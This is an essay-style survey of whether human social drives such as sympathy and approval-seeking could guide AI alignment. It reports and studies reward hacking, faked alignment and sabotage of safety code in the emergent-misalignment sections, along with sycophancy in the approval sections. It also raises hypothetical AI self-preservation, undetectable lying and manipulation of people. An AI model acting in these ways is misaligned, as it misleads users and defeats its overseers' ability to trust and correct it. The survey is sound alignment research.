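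These failures are partly motivated. Suppose thinking about a suffering friend reduces a person's reward by 5 units, helping would end the suffering but take effort that reduces reward by 2, and looking away doesn't reduce it at all. Sympathy Reward alone then favours looking away. People can also stop the discomfort by deciding the sufferer deserved it. Byrnes says the puzzle is why anyone ever pays attention to a suffering friend. Part of his answer is Approval Reward, since people like to imagine that others admire their compassion. He also mentions anxiety, which can hold a person's attention on something unpleasant, and other drives such as love. Sympathy Reward alone therefore doesn't explain human kindness.

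Other people's judgements can make looking away even more attractive. Jai, a blogger, observed that people who partly solve a problem often attract more blame than people who ignore it. Byrnes attributes this to everyone learning to judge how sympathetic others are by how they act around someone in trouble. Someone who helps a little and leaves in a relaxed mood seems cold, even if they did more good than their critics, whereas someone who never came near the trouble has revealed nothing about how sympathetic they are.

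The opposite mistake is sympathy for things that don't need it, as when children worry about teddy bears. Byrnes's adult example is Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who tried to help the company's chatbot LaMDA, which he believed was sentient. Byrnes takes no position on whether insects have feelings, but notes that if they don't, people who campaign for their welfare are wasting their money. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes's later essay, adds that people can change what they care about. Someone who regards bees as little machines may start to care about them after reading a blog post or finding that their friends now do.

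Whether any of these is a mistake depends on whose goal we judge it by. If the goal is to spread a person's genes, concern for aliens who can never affect Earth is as much a misfire as concern for a teddy bear. Concern for the aliens is a success only to people who think that all suffering counts. A designer who copied Sympathy Reward to make an AI care about humans could get similar misfires. The AI might also care about things the designer never intended, such as game characters or other AI systems, and it might not care about some humans.

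Sympathy also makes people easier to manipulate, because others can gain by showing distress, whether or not they feel it. Cuckoo chicks exploit their hosts in a similar way.

### What caregivers and culture contribute

Caregivers also reward children directly, with smiles, praise and scolding, and children keep many of the resulting habits after they leave home. An ordinary reinforcement learner would not keep them once the rewards stopped. *Value Internalization* (Rong and Kleiman-Weiner, 2024) simulates this problem and a possible solution.

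Their learner moves around a five-by-five grid with three obstacles. It loses 0.045 points for each step forward, and a simulated caregiver gives it 0.4 points when it reaches a green square. After 6,000 rounds, the caregiver leaves. An ordinary learner soon stops going to the green square, because it still loses points for moving and no longer gets any for arriving.

The other version of the learner stores the caregiver's rewards and trains a second network to predict them. Its total reward is

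U = R_e + P·R_s + (1 − P)·R_i

Here R_e is the penalty for moving, R_s is the caregiver's reward and R_i is the second network's prediction. P is 1 while the caregiver is present and 0 afterwards, so the prediction replaces the caregiver's reward when the caregiver leaves. This learner kept reaching the square as often as one whose caregiver had stayed. In another test, Rong and Kleiman-Weiner trained it on grids with one obstacle, then moved it to grids with five and removed the caregiver. It kept improving, and its final scores were statistically indistinguishable from those of a learner that still received the caregiver's rewards.

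In another version of the experiment, a second player wanted to reach the green square, but a boulder blocked the way and only the learner could move it. The caregiver rewarded the learner when the other player arrived. After the caregiver left, the ordinary learner stopped helping, while the learner with the internal reward kept helping on new grids.

The internal reward resembles Byrnes's predictor, because it learns only while the caregiver is present and keeps responding afterwards. This supports the claim that an external reward can become a lasting internal one. But the caregiver's reward was not crude, since it depended on exactly the outcome that Rong and Kleiman-Weiner wanted, and the learner received it over thousands of rounds. Nothing in the grid had feelings, so the learner came to value the other player's position and had no concept of that player's wellbeing.

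Real caregivers are less precise. A parent would probably praise the child for moving the boulder, and a simple learner would learn that moving boulders is the goal. Too little feedback also causes problems. The second network's error fell roughly tenfold each time the amount of feedback doubled. When Rong and Kleiman-Weiner trained it on one-twelfth of the data, the learner walked in loops that earned more and more internal reward, and it reached the green square less and less often. This is the same failure as over-optimising a reward model, and they note that their method resembles training language models on human ratings.

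They also propose a rule for when a child is ready for independence:

∂B/∂n < ∂C/∂n

B is the benefit of n rewards from the caregiver, and C is their cost to caregiver and child. The child is ready when one more reward would add more to C than to B. Nobody can calculate this point for a single child, but Rong and Kleiman-Weiner suggest that a culture could estimate the average over many generations. Developers of a new kind of AI have no such record.

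If parents' rewards already favour helping others, some of what a child learns about kindness comes from the parents rather than the genome. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner also argue that innate rewards cannot explain why societies differ so much in what their members find rewarding, or why some people put family first while others try to be impartial.

Beren Millidge goes further in *Computational anatomy of human values* (2023). He argues that human values are mainly linguistic concepts, which people learn much as a language model learns from text, and that low-level rewards then connect these concepts to behaviour. He warns that much of this is speculative and many details are probably wrong. If he is broadly right, the genome's rewards could be crude because culture supplies most of the content. Byrnes replies that people absorb culture because their innate drives make them want to, especially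 from people they admire. Neither view gives good support to the idea that crude rewards are enough by themselves.

Adults also behave well partly because other people would object if they didn't. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute note in *AI alignment is a human problem* that AI systems remain outside the norms and institutions that constrain people. Human kindness therefore shows how people behave under those constraints.

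### Is a crude reward enough?

Pope and Turner think that the innate rewards are crude and that kindness develops from them through learning. Their theory describes "shards", which CHAI summarises as learned influences on decisions that become active in certain contexts. A shard that favours friends could widen into care for strangers as a child meets more people, hears stories about them and learns moral principles. If they are right, a designer may only need to reward the right behaviour in a learner that already has suitable concepts.

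Byrnes accepts that the detectors are crude, but he thinks the rest of the machinery, including the gated predictor and the friend-or-enemy setting, is not. A designer who supplied only the equivalent of a smile detector would leave out most of that machinery.

Human sympathy is uneven, as Pope and Turner's theory predicts, since a value that formed in some contexts should be weak in others. But people also go on caring about friends who have been away for years, which fits Byrnes's view better. In practice, Pope and Turner's reading lends some support to output-only rewards, while Byrnes's supports internal-state rewards.

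Byrnes also doubts that Sympathy Reward would be safe even if a designer reproduced it perfectly. It makes a person want others to feel good, by whatever means. In people, it provides some motive to slip an antidepressant into an unhappy friend's drink, or to force somebody into a machine that simulates a happy life. He thinks it once helped to motivate lobotomies. Other motives, above all those from Approval Reward, usually prevent such acts. A very capable AI with Sympathy Reward alone might strap everyone to tables and give them heroin, or replace humanity with whatever feels the most pleasure. He would therefore combine the two rewards and leave out Schadenfreude Reward and Provocation Reward. He treats human instincts as a starting point that designers should study and modify.

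Soares rejects the argument from kindness more thoroughly in *Niceness is unnatural* (2022). He concedes that sociopathy has not spread through the whole population, which suggests that caring about others in a way they can verify benefits humans. But he argues that kindness spread because kind people formed alliances more easily and so had more children, and there are other ways to form alliances, such as building a reputation for honesty or having a mind that others can easily read. A young AI that learned to cooperate might settle on one of these and never come to care about anyone.

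Soares adds that kindness has many settings, such as how far to adopt other people's goals, how long to be patient and which kinds of cheating to punish. Human ancestors' circumstances fixed these settings, and an AI with different ones might do something that no human would recognise as kind. He also thinks it plausible that people understand others with the same machinery they use for themselves, so that imagining someone's pain comes close to feeling it. An AI might lack this machinery.

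His last point is that an AI might reflect on its kindness differently than people do. A person's wish to save a drowning child is much stronger when the child is in view than when far away. Many people who notice this inconsistency conclude that they should do more for distant children. An AI whose kindness appeared only when a smiling human stood in front of its camera might notice the same kind of inconsistency and resolve it by discarding kindness.

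One commenter suggested that Soares should have called niceness "contingent", since kind behaviour is common in nature. That seems fair, and it leaves most of his case intact. His case is strongest for an AI that would have to develop kindness under pressure to cooperate. A language model instead starts from an enormous amount of human writing, which already reflects the human settings, and Carauleanu and colleagues found that a short training run can make a model represent itself and others more similarly. But knowing how kind people behave doesn't guarantee a stable motive to behave that way, so the point about reflection applies to language models too.

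### Narrow training signals in language models

Experiments on language models test more directly whether a narrow signal can produce a broad disposition. In February 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant responds to a request for code with insecure code and doesn't mention the security hole. On a selected set of questions unrelated to programming, the fine-tuned model gave malicious answers about 20% of the time, and some of them recommended that AIs enslave humans. The original model gave none. The researchers named the effect in their paper, *Emergent Misalignment*.

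In the control experiment, the user asked for insecure code for a good reason, such as a class on computer security, and training on similar code did not make the model malicious. The important difference was what the examples implied about the assistant that wrote the code. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a later paper from OpenAI, supports this. It uses a sparse autoencoder to find a feature linked to morally dubious characters in the model's earlier training text, and reports that this feature became more active after the bad training. Training on a few hundred harmless examples restored good behaviour.

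The effect can also come from rewards. Reward hacking means earning a high score in a way the designers did not intend, such as making a program's tests pass without writing a program that works. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, which Anthropic published in November 2025, describes a model that was given documents about such tricks and then trained on real coding tasks in which the tricks worked. The model learned to cheat and also became willing to cooperate with malicious users and to fake good behaviour. When asked to work on code for AI safety research, it tried to sabotage the code in 12% of attempts.

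After ordinary safety training on chat conversations, the model behaved well in chats but continued to misbehave on longer tasks in which it acted by itself. This resembles a shard that is active only in some contexts. Inoculation prompting worked much better. When the training instructions described the cheating as acceptable, the model still cheated, but its misbehaviour elsewhere fell by 75 to 90%. The reward was the same with and without these instructions, so the spread of misbehaviour depended on what the cheating meant in context.

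So a crude signal can change a learner's general disposition, as the argument from kindness requires. Rewarding a few kind acts could plausibly bring out a kind character too, and OpenAI's repair with harmless examples is mild evidence for this. But the models had learned about heroes and villains from text in earlier training, so the signal only had to strengthen a character they could already represent. A newborn has no such characters to choose from, so the experiments are better evidence about language models than about how children become kind.

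They also show the harm a flawed signal can do. If some tricks can fool a grader, the model may learn more than those tricks and generalise from them to a character who cheats. Researchers judge the result by what the models write and do, and this evidence cannot settle whether a model that behaves kindly cares about anyone.

### Maternal instincts for AI

Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks helped to found modern AI, has made the best-known proposal for building care into AI. At the Ai4 conference in August 2025, he predicted that any intelligent AI that pursues goals will soon try to stay alive and gain more control. He argued that developers should make such systems care about people as a mother cares about her baby, rather than try to dominate them, and that AI without this care will replace us (Fortune, 2025). He said a mother and baby are the only example we have of a less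 intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one.

According to Entrepreneur, Hinton said that he knew of no technical method for doing this but that researchers had to look for one. He has kept repeating the idea, including in a Canadian radio interview in February 2026. He prefers AI mothers to AI assistants because people can fire an assistant but not their mother.

TechCentral.ie calls the comparison sexist, though not necessarily on purpose, because it assumes that care is feminine. Hinton's reasoning would work as well with fathers, so the objection applies more to the metaphor than to the plan.

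The biology raises other difficulties. A baby controls its mother through cues that somebody else could imitate, such as its cry and its face. The experiments with fostered rats suggest that a mother's care also depends partly on the care she once received.

A baby's control over its mother is also limited. She responds when it cries, but she decides what it eats, when it sleeps and where it goes, often against its protests. That is appropriate for a baby, which will grow up and make these decisions itself. Humans in the care of a much more intelligent AI might never get to make them, and a system that cared only about their wellbeing would have little reason to let them. This is a milder version of Byrnes's worry about Sympathy Reward.

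Mothers also favour their own children over other people's. A maternal AI could be devoted to the company or country that trained it and indifferent to everyone else, so a designer would have to decide whom it should treat as its children.

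## Is a model trained on human approval like a person who seeks approval?

A mother cares for her baby whether or not the baby approves of her, but approval matters much more between adults. Byrnes thinks the drive for approval accounts for much of people's honesty and helpfulness, and he would give an AI a version of that drive to restrain its sympathy. Developers already train language models on human approval, and one well-documented result is sycophancy. But a rater's approval reaches a model very differently from how a friend's admiration reaches a person.

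### One signal with several effects

In the example of Zoe and her listener, Approval Reward makes the listener feel good when Zoe is pleased with them and bad when she disapproves. Byrnes argues that several motives follow from this one reward, depending on what pleased Zoe. If the listener did something for her, they learn to seek credit and avoid blame. If she is simply glad to see them, they learn to seek status, in the sense of being liked and admired. If she likes their honesty or their clothes, they learn to follow her norms. This also explains why people are selective about whose norms they follow. Thirteen-year-olds copy seventeen-year-olds and ignore forty-year-olds because they admire only the seventeen-year-olds.

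Byrnes used to attribute the hurt at Rita's remark to a separate innate drive to feel liked and admired. He now treats that wish as a by-product of Approval Reward, and he claims that the genome could not directly encode a drive for status. Status depends on what many people think of someone, so it is represented only in a learned model of the social world, and no innate detector responds to it. Evolution may have favoured people who gained status, but it could make people seek status only through rewards that a simple circuit can compute.

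The rival view, which Byrnes associates with Kevin Simler and Robin Hanson, is that people mostly seek prestige and hide this from themselves. Byrnes thinks the genome cannot build in this self-deception either. He compares the genome to a programmer who writes the training code for an image classifier but does not control its training pictures, and so cannot change the code to make the classifier confused about the tyres of one particular car.

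The two views rarely predict different behaviour. When a man brings Zoe good news, on one view he wants her to admire him later, and on the other he enjoys her pleasure now. Byrnes's best case is someone who defends a principle while expecting everyone to scorn them for it. Even then, the person may hope for admiration from a different group or a later generation.

A reader objected that approval cannot explain why people began to punish those who break norms, because punishing a liar shows a love of honesty only if people already expect lovers of honesty to punish liars. Byrnes answered with the example of two sisters who want different dinners. Each gets angry at the other for standing in her way, which has nothing to do with approval. Once everybody has learned that people get angry at what they dislike, anger at a liar becomes a way to show a liking for honesty and so can earn approval.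 Byrnes has not worked out what turns someone from a friend into an enemy.

### Pride and imagined audiences

The short-term predictor responds to thoughts as well as sights, so imagining Zoe's approval produces a weaker version of the reward. Someone whose friends like baggy jeans gets a little of that reward from putting on a pair at home. Byrnes thinks this is much of what people call pride. He guesses that a typical person turns their attention to how they would look to others about 10,000 times a day, mostly without noticing. He feels an urge to reread his essays after somebody he respects has praised them, and he suspects he enjoys imagining that person reading each paragraph.

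Pride could also explain how people carry out long plans. Someone saving for a car gives up pleasures for months before getting it, but in Byrnes's account the reward starts at once, because they can already imagine their friends admiring their thrift.

But the same drive also makes people sugar-coat bad news and compete for credit, and it makes powerful people enjoy being surrounded by flatterers. If friends disapprove of a hobby, it is easier to stop mentioning it, or to find new friends, than to give up the hobby. Flattery is therefore a normal result of approval-seeking in people too.

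Byrnes's evidence comes mostly from everyday life, and nobody has identified the neurons that would produce the Approval Reward signal. He thinks sociopaths appeal to pity so readily because they have little or no Approval Reward, so they lose nothing by looking pitiful. This behavior fits the theory, but a person who cares little about others might use pity simply because it works.

### Sycophancy before 2026

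Approval enters the training of language models through people who compare answers, users who rate them, and other models that grade them against written criteria. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) studied the first of these in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* and found sycophancy in all five AI assistants they tested. They also analysed about 15,000 human comparisons from data Anthropic had published. After they controlled for truthfulness and other qualities, raters were still more likely to prefer an answer that matched the user's beliefs.

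In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it had made the model too flattering. According to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which weakened the main reward signal that had been holding sycophancy in check. OpenAI released the update after its tests and a trial with some users looked good, although some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. The trial was a poor check because it largely measured whether users liked the answers, and the new reward was already encouraging answers that users liked.

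Users may not object to sycophancy even when it harms them. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, tested eleven models and found that they affirmed users' actions 50% more often than humans did. They then ran two experiments with 1,604 people. In one, participants discussed a real conflict from their lives with a model. Those who talked to a sycophantic model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers higher, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

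### How a small preference can grow

A slight preference for flattery among raters is enough for training to increase it. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses prompts in which the user states a false belief and the model either agrees with it or corrects it. Suppose the model agrees 20% of the time before training, and the reward model scores agreement one point higher than correction. Under the rule given earlier, training multiplies an answer's probability by e^(c·r), so agreement rises to about 40% with c = 1 and about 65% with c = 2. If the model is already confident and agrees only 1% of the time, the same one-point gap raises agreement to less than 3% with c = 1.

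The sign of the gap depends on how strongly raters feel as well as on how many side with the user. Shapira and colleagues take the log-odds that raters choose an agreeing answer over a correcting one, then average over all such pairs. Suppose raters choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 1% of the time in the tenth. The average is 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60, or about −0.09, so the reward model would learn to favour correction slightly, even though raters favour agreement in most pairs.

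To see how often reward models favour agreement, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions and added a hint suggesting a wrong answer, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". For each question they generated 64 answers that accepted the mistake and 64 that corrected it, and scored them all with public reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. Using a reward model to choose the best of several answers increased sycophancy on these prompts and decreased it on the others.

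As a remedy, they propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever the model agrees with a false belief. In the example, a one-point penalty would hold agreement at 20%. They prove that a suitable penalty prevents an increase in sycophancy while changing the trained model as little as possible, but they did not train a model with it. The designer would need a detector for agreement with false beliefs, but such agreement is often implicit. This brings back the pointing problem, and a model could learn to exploit the detector's mistakes.

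### How much sycophancy comes from approval?

On average, people seem to have only a weak preference for agreement. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) counted agreement as sycophantic only when the user's claim called for correction or qualification. They graded the answers in three sets of human comparisons with a language model, whose judgements matched those of human graders about 92% of the time. The table shows how often people preferred the more agreeable answer and how often they preferred the less agreeable one; the rest were ties.

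| Data | Who chose | Preferred answer more agreeable | Less agreeable | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers imagining that they had written the request | 35.5% | 24.9% | 10.6 points |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of a public website | 28.4% | 19.8% | 8.6 points |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | 15.8% | 14.3% | 1.5 points |

Some of this preference is harmless, because people should prefer agreement when the user is right. Results in the more worrying cases vary by dataset. When users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the difference was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena but −2.3 points in Community Alignment, where people were more inclined to choose the less agreeable answer.

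These averages are compatible with Shapira and colleagues' result. Even when the average difference is only a few points, raters can clearly favour agreement on many prompts, and training will amplify agreement on those prompts. Still, the measurements are evidence against the simple explanation that people love flattery and so teach it to models.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues also looked for other sources of inappropriate agreement. They had a language model turn values such as empathy and social harmony into grading criteria, then trained a small model on them. After 1,000 steps, criteria that emphasised a value produced 2.95 points more inappropriate agreement than criteria that suppressed it. The researchers had picked values likely to have this effect, and values picked at random raised agreement in some cases and lowered it in others. The largest effect came after training, when placing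 a profile of the user just before their question raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 points across 14 models.

Sycophancy also begins before anyone has approved of anything the model wrote. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 versions of models from five families, from the base model, which has only learned to continue text, to the released assistant. They asked multiple-choice questions and added a claim for a wrong answer, then measured two things:

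lead = log p(own answer) − log p(suggested answer)

push = lead without the claim − lead with the claim

A model switches to the suggested answer only if the claim's push is at least as large as the lead of the model's own answer. If the model gives its own answer a probability of 0.6 and the wrong one 0.2, the lead is about 1.1, so a push of 1.4 changes its answer. With probabilities of 0.95 and 0.01, the lead is about 4.6, and the same push doesn't change the answer. Post-training made the leads two to twenty times larger, so released models can switch less often than base models even if the claim moves them just as far.

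Every base model already gave more weight to a professor's claim than to one from a stranger who is usually wrong. This deference comes from learning to predict text and is often sensible, since a professor's claim is some evidence. But when the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right" without offering a reason, base models mostly kept their correct answers. Released models gave up more than half of the answers they held least firmly, and between 6% and 52% of those they held most firmly.

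Approval is only part of the explanation even here. In the Tülu-3 family, the model gave way most readily after it was trained on example conversations, and later training on preferences made it less likely to give way. In the OLMo-2 family, the model gave way more readily after every stage. Yao and colleagues mainly tested models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, on short answers without reasoning, so larger assistants may behave differently.

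### Approval from a friend and from a reward model

| | A person who seeks approval | A language model trained on approval |
|---|---|---|
| Who approves | People the learner knows or imagines, some of whom matter more than others | Strangers, users or another model |
| Does the approver remember? | Yes, and forms an opinion of the person | A frozen reward model scores each answer separately |
| Do lies come to light later? | Often, and they cost approval | Sometimes, but usually after the reward has done its work |
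| Does the learner value the approver? | Yes, and approval from someone unimportant counts for little | The reward has the same effect whoever it came from |
| Is there an inner audience? | An imagined person approves or disapproves of a plan in advance | Not in the reward, although the model may imitate people who have one |

What a person or a model learns from approval partly depends on who gives it. People choose whom to admire, whereas developers choose a model's raters. Raters who judge answers to their own questions may reward a mistake because they share it. Shapira and colleagues therefore suspect that training on such ratings produces more sycophancy than training on ratings from independent raters, but have not tested this.

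Flattery is riskier for a person than for a model because the person flattered may discover it later and remember who did it. Suppose a flattering answer earns one point more than an honest one, but the user discovers the flattery a month later and would then take away five. A friend could withdraw approval after such a discovery. A click recorded on the first day captures only the extra point, so a reward model trained on such clicks learns to award it. Developers could ask users for a second rating a month later, which would put the model in a position more like that of a person who flatters a friend. This would help only with flattery that users eventually notice, and the people in Cheng and colleagues' experiments trusted the sycophantic model more.

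Personalisation can help an assistant match its user's opinions more closely. But the reward model that judges it has no memory of it, so unlike a flattering friend, the assistant has no reputation to lose with its judge.

People also discount approval from those they don't admire, and praise from an enemy may even feel unpleasant. A language model's training has no corresponding step, because the update depends on the reward and not on the model's opinion of whoever supplied it. Human approval-seeking is therefore more selective, although people can select badly, as when a teenager admires the wrong crowd.

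The last difference matters most to Byrnes. In *6 reasons why "alignment-is-hard" discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, he imagines a trainer who secretly presses a reward button whenever a robot follows the rules. Byrnes expects the robot to develop a "desire to be noticed following the rules" rather than pride in following them, because the reward depends on the trainer noticing. Approval Reward also responds to a person's own thoughts, such as imagining how a friend would see a plan that nobody will discover. It is therefore an internal-state reward, whereas training on ratings uses an output-only one.

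Byrnes takes no position on whether more capable language models will keep the concern for approval that they pick up by imitating people. Sycophancy in models is thus poor evidence of how an AI with a true copy of the human drive would behave, and the honesty of proud people is poor evidence that ratings will make a model honest.

### A judge inside the learner

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed in the 2010s that developers build agents that do only what their supervisors would approve of. An agent that simply maximises a supervisor's approval has a reason to deceive the supervisor. Abram Demski, another researcher, pointed out that this changes if each plan is evaluated using the supervisor's present judgement before the agent acts. A plan to deceive the supervisor will then score badly, because the supervisor doesn't want to be deceived.

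In *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics*, Byrnes (2026) doubts IDA, Christiano's proposed training method, but wants to rescue the idea behind it. He thinks human pride depends on the imagined approval of people we admire. For example, Alex greatly admires Hugh, who prizes honesty, and considers tricking Hugh into thinking Alex is honest. The real Hugh would be impressed if the trick worked. But the Hugh that Alex imagines is appalled by the plan immediately, and Alex feels that as a reason against it, though other motives may still lead Alex to lie.

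A designer who copied this arrangement would face two problems that Demski had raised. No human can inspect every plan, so the AI would need a learned stand-in for the supervisor, and the stand-in may be wrong. It may also be unable to judge plans that use ideas the supervisor has never heard of. Byrnes notes that people can take pride in conduct that a cartoon character would admire, even though the character could not assess their work. Perhaps the inner audience needs to judge only how an agent behaves while working, and something else can judge the work.

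One reader asked what would correct an imagined audience whose opinions had drifted from what is good, since a cartoon character, unlike a real friend, can't object. Byrnes replied that he was not offering a plan. He said that if even a few people act from this kind of pride, a brain can support it, and he hopes to learn how.

### Two routes to pride in honesty

Byrnes describes two ways an AI with Approval Reward might come to take pride in honesty. In the first, it admires people who value honesty and picks up the value from them. In the second, it innately dislikes confusion and enjoys understanding things, so it enjoys the company of people who explain things truthfully and clearly, and comes to admire them. Approval Reward then makes it proud to be truthful and clear itself.

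Byrnes prefers the second route because a designer can choose whose approval an AI wants but has little control over how it learns to win that approval. Hugh will approve of some honest acts and some that only look honest. His approval is common to both, so the AI may learn to seek it by whatever means work. Byrnes also thinks that "coming across as honest" is easier to learn than honesty, because how the AI comes across helps to predict Hugh's immediate reaction, while its truthfulness often makes no visible difference. A designer could try to stop this learning after the AI finds honest ways to win approval and before it finds dishonest ones, but Byrnes doubts that it would find the honest ones first.

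The second route depends on a mechanism that Byrnes understands less well. People tend to expect others to share their enthusiasms. Byrnes describes an eight-year-old who begs an adult to watch him beat a video game. The adult says he doesn't care, both before and after watching, but the boy beams and thanks him. The boy's own excitement seems to affect how he thinks the adult feels. In the same way, an AI that delights in understanding might enjoy sharing what it has understood. If the effect rests on a false belief about other people, a capable AI would soon correct the belief and lose the motive. Byrnes leans towards thinking that the effect comes from an association between thoughts that can survive without the false belief, but he is unsure.

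As part of his case, Byrnes says he thinks his own scruples about honesty came by the second route, and he admits that this makes the idea feel familiar. One person's view of his own motives is weak evidence, particularly about how he acquired them. The starting point, a dislike of confusion, is also close to curiosity, which Byrnes elsewhere counts as a drive that makes an AI harder to align. He grants that any capable agent will want to avoid confusion in order to pursue its goals. The drive would make an AI honest only if the social part worked as well, since a scientist, for example, may love finding things out and still mislead a rival.

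The argument against the first route seems stronger than the argument for the second. It matches what happens in reward models, where labels that fit both honesty and the appearance of honesty don't determine which one the model learns. Byrnes would still give an AI some desire for real people's approval, since an AI that shares what it learns needs somebody to share it with.

### Would pride survive if nobody could find out?

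Approval Reward can discourage secret wrongdoing for a while. Even if Alice is sure that Bob will never discover something he would dislike, the situation resembles others in which people did find out, so her predictor still responds to it. Byrnes compares this to sitting on a sealed box that contains a giant spider. Knowing that the spider can't escape doesn't immediately stop the anxiety.

Byrnes is less sure what would happen over the long run, or in an AI with far more power than the people around it, and he has written a dialogue on the question between a pessimist and an optimist. The pessimist begins with Byrnes's own experience. When Byrnes is tempted to say something untrue, he imagines being caught and feels ashamed, and he imagines it because getting caught is at least possible. The pessimist argues that a very capable AI could find lies that were practically impossible to discover,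 and then nothing would hold it back. If it wanted admiration, it might get the most by altering people's minds so that they adored it.

The optimist answers that Byrnes worries about being caught in a lie even when the other person wouldn't mind, but is hardly bothered by disagreeing in public with people who will think less of him for it. This suggests that he fears failing his own standard rather than displeasing other people. An AI that took its standard from a cartoon character would also have nobody to manipulate, since the character has no mind to alter.

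The pessimist replies that people without social contact or with unchecked power tend to start thinking or behaving badly. Imagined approval may need occasional real approval to keep working. The optimist cites Lee Kuan Yew, who governed Singapore for some thirty years and, in Byrnes's view, stayed fairly sane and humble. But Lee did not have absolute power, and he had to deal with colleagues and foreign governments, so his example does not answer the pessimist.

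Byrnes concludes that pride can survive extreme differences in power, but only if the designer sets up the learner in the right way, and he does not yet know everything this requires. He distinguishes pride from the fear of being caught. An AI with only that fear would wait until it had a plan good enough to remove the risk.

We can't settle this disagreement from human history, because even the most powerful rulers depended on other people and could lose their positions. Researchers could test an AI in simulations where its lies can't be discovered. But the results would mean little if the AI suspected a test, because it would have a reason to behave well whether pride or fear motivated it.

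## What happens to the target when the learner's concepts change?

Pride in honesty will keep an AI honest only while its concept of honesty stays close to what its designers meant. Learners keep changing after a reward becomes attached to a concept, and the change can take two forms.

In representation drift, the learner keeps the concept but encodes it in a different pattern of activations, so a probe trained on the old pattern no longer measures the concept correctly. In a concept revision, the learner's understanding of the world changes and the old concept no longer fits it. For instance, a model might learn to mislead people using only true sentences. If every dishonest passage in the probe's training data contained a false statement, those examples can't settle whether this counts as lying. Refitting a probe can repair drift, but it doesn't determine what an old goal means in a new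 situation.

### A concept that rotates

A linear probe adds up weighted activations, so it responds only to differences along one direction. Suppose that honest and dishonest passages lie 10 units apart along that direction, and that further training rotates the line between the two groups by an angle θ. The old probe then picks up only part of the separation:

separation along the probe's direction = 10 × cos θ

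A rotation of 30 degrees leaves 8.7 units, a loss of 13%, and a rotation of 60 degrees leaves half. A rotation of 90 degrees leaves nothing, even though the model may distinguish honest from dishonest passages as well as before.

The effect on accuracy depends on how much the scores of honest and dishonest passages overlap, but a moderate rotation has little effect on a good probe. If each group's scores are normally distributed with the same standard deviation, and the means are d standard deviations apart, the probe ranks a random dishonest passage above a random honest one with probability Φ(d/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With d = 2 this is 92%. A 30-degree rotation lowers it to 89%, a 60-degree rotation to 76%, and a 90-degree rotation to 50%, the same as guessing.

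Real models fit this picture quite well. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes on four base models to recognise harmful requests. The 450 training prompts included safe requests with alarming words, such as a question about killing a Python process. Tsatsos then applied each probe, unchanged, to two models built from the same base, the developer's own chat model and a reasoning model made by distillation (training on text that a stronger model wrote). The direction separating harmful from safe prompts had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees. The AUC, which is the probability that a probe ranks a random harmful prompt above a random safe one, changed by between −0.011 and +0.027.

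The cosine rule predicts that rotation alone would leave the probes with 82–86% of the available separation in the distilled models, but they kept 88–98%. Tsatsos suggests that part of the movement was at right angles to the probe's weights, where it doesn't affect the score. Directions unrelated to safety, such as whether a prompt starts with "How", rotated about as far, and the angle of rotation did not predict the change in accuracy. A designer should therefore test an old probe on the new model rather than measure how far its direction has moved.

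The probes' cut-offs held up less well than their rankings. On a second set of prompts, the original probes flagged 29–42% of harmless requests that sound dangerous. On the distilled models, with the same cut-off, they flagged 38–68%. This matters for a reward because training may depend on the scores themselves as well as the order of the answers.

Features from sparse autoencoders show a similar mixture. In a 2024 test cited by Tsatsos, Kissane and colleagues applied autoencoders trained on base models to the chat versions of those models. For Mistral-7B, the base model's autoencoder worked almost as well as one trained on the chat model, but for a small Gemma model it worked poorly. In a 2026 study that Tsatsos also cites, Galichin and colleagues found that a base model's features stayed relevant in the chat model but became active in different patterns, which they call feature drift.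 A developer's label for a feature may therefore be out of date after fine-tuning.

Some concepts transfer worse than others. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) compared the direction for refusing requests in base models and their post-trained versions. Post-training changed the direction, and the base model's version was of limited use for steering the later models. Steering tests whether adding a direction changes behaviour, which is different from reading a concept. But post-training deliberately teaches refusal, and a designer who trains a model on honesty should expect the same difficulty, because the concept the reward targets may be the one training alters most.

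A probe can also fail when the concept has not changed. *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism* (2026) trained probes on a model's activations under one prompt, then applied them after adapting the prompt. Their scores fell from between 0.77 and 0.83 to between 0.16 and 0.73. Padding the prompt to the same length lowered them similarly, so the drop did not show that adaptation had changed how the model worked.

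Drift may also continue after behaviour has settled. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) distinguishes a fast suppression of behaviour from a slower drift in representations. The experiments fine-tune models on text from a grammar with some of its rules deleted. They then fit probes on sentences that use only the remaining rules, and test whether those probes can still recover the structure of sentences that use the deleted ones. If the pattern holds for concepts such as honesty, a developer who checks a probe only once, as soon as the behaviour looks right, may miss later drift.

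### Goodfire's transfer test

Goodfire's probes read a frozen copy of Gemma during training, so changes in the trained model's internal representations could not distort the reward. Running both models doubles the memory needed for weights, so after training Goodfire tested whether it could discard the copy. The probes picked the best of 32 continuations from the trained model, once using the original model's activations and once using the trained model's. The shares of false claims that the model fixed and retracted were essentially the same either way.

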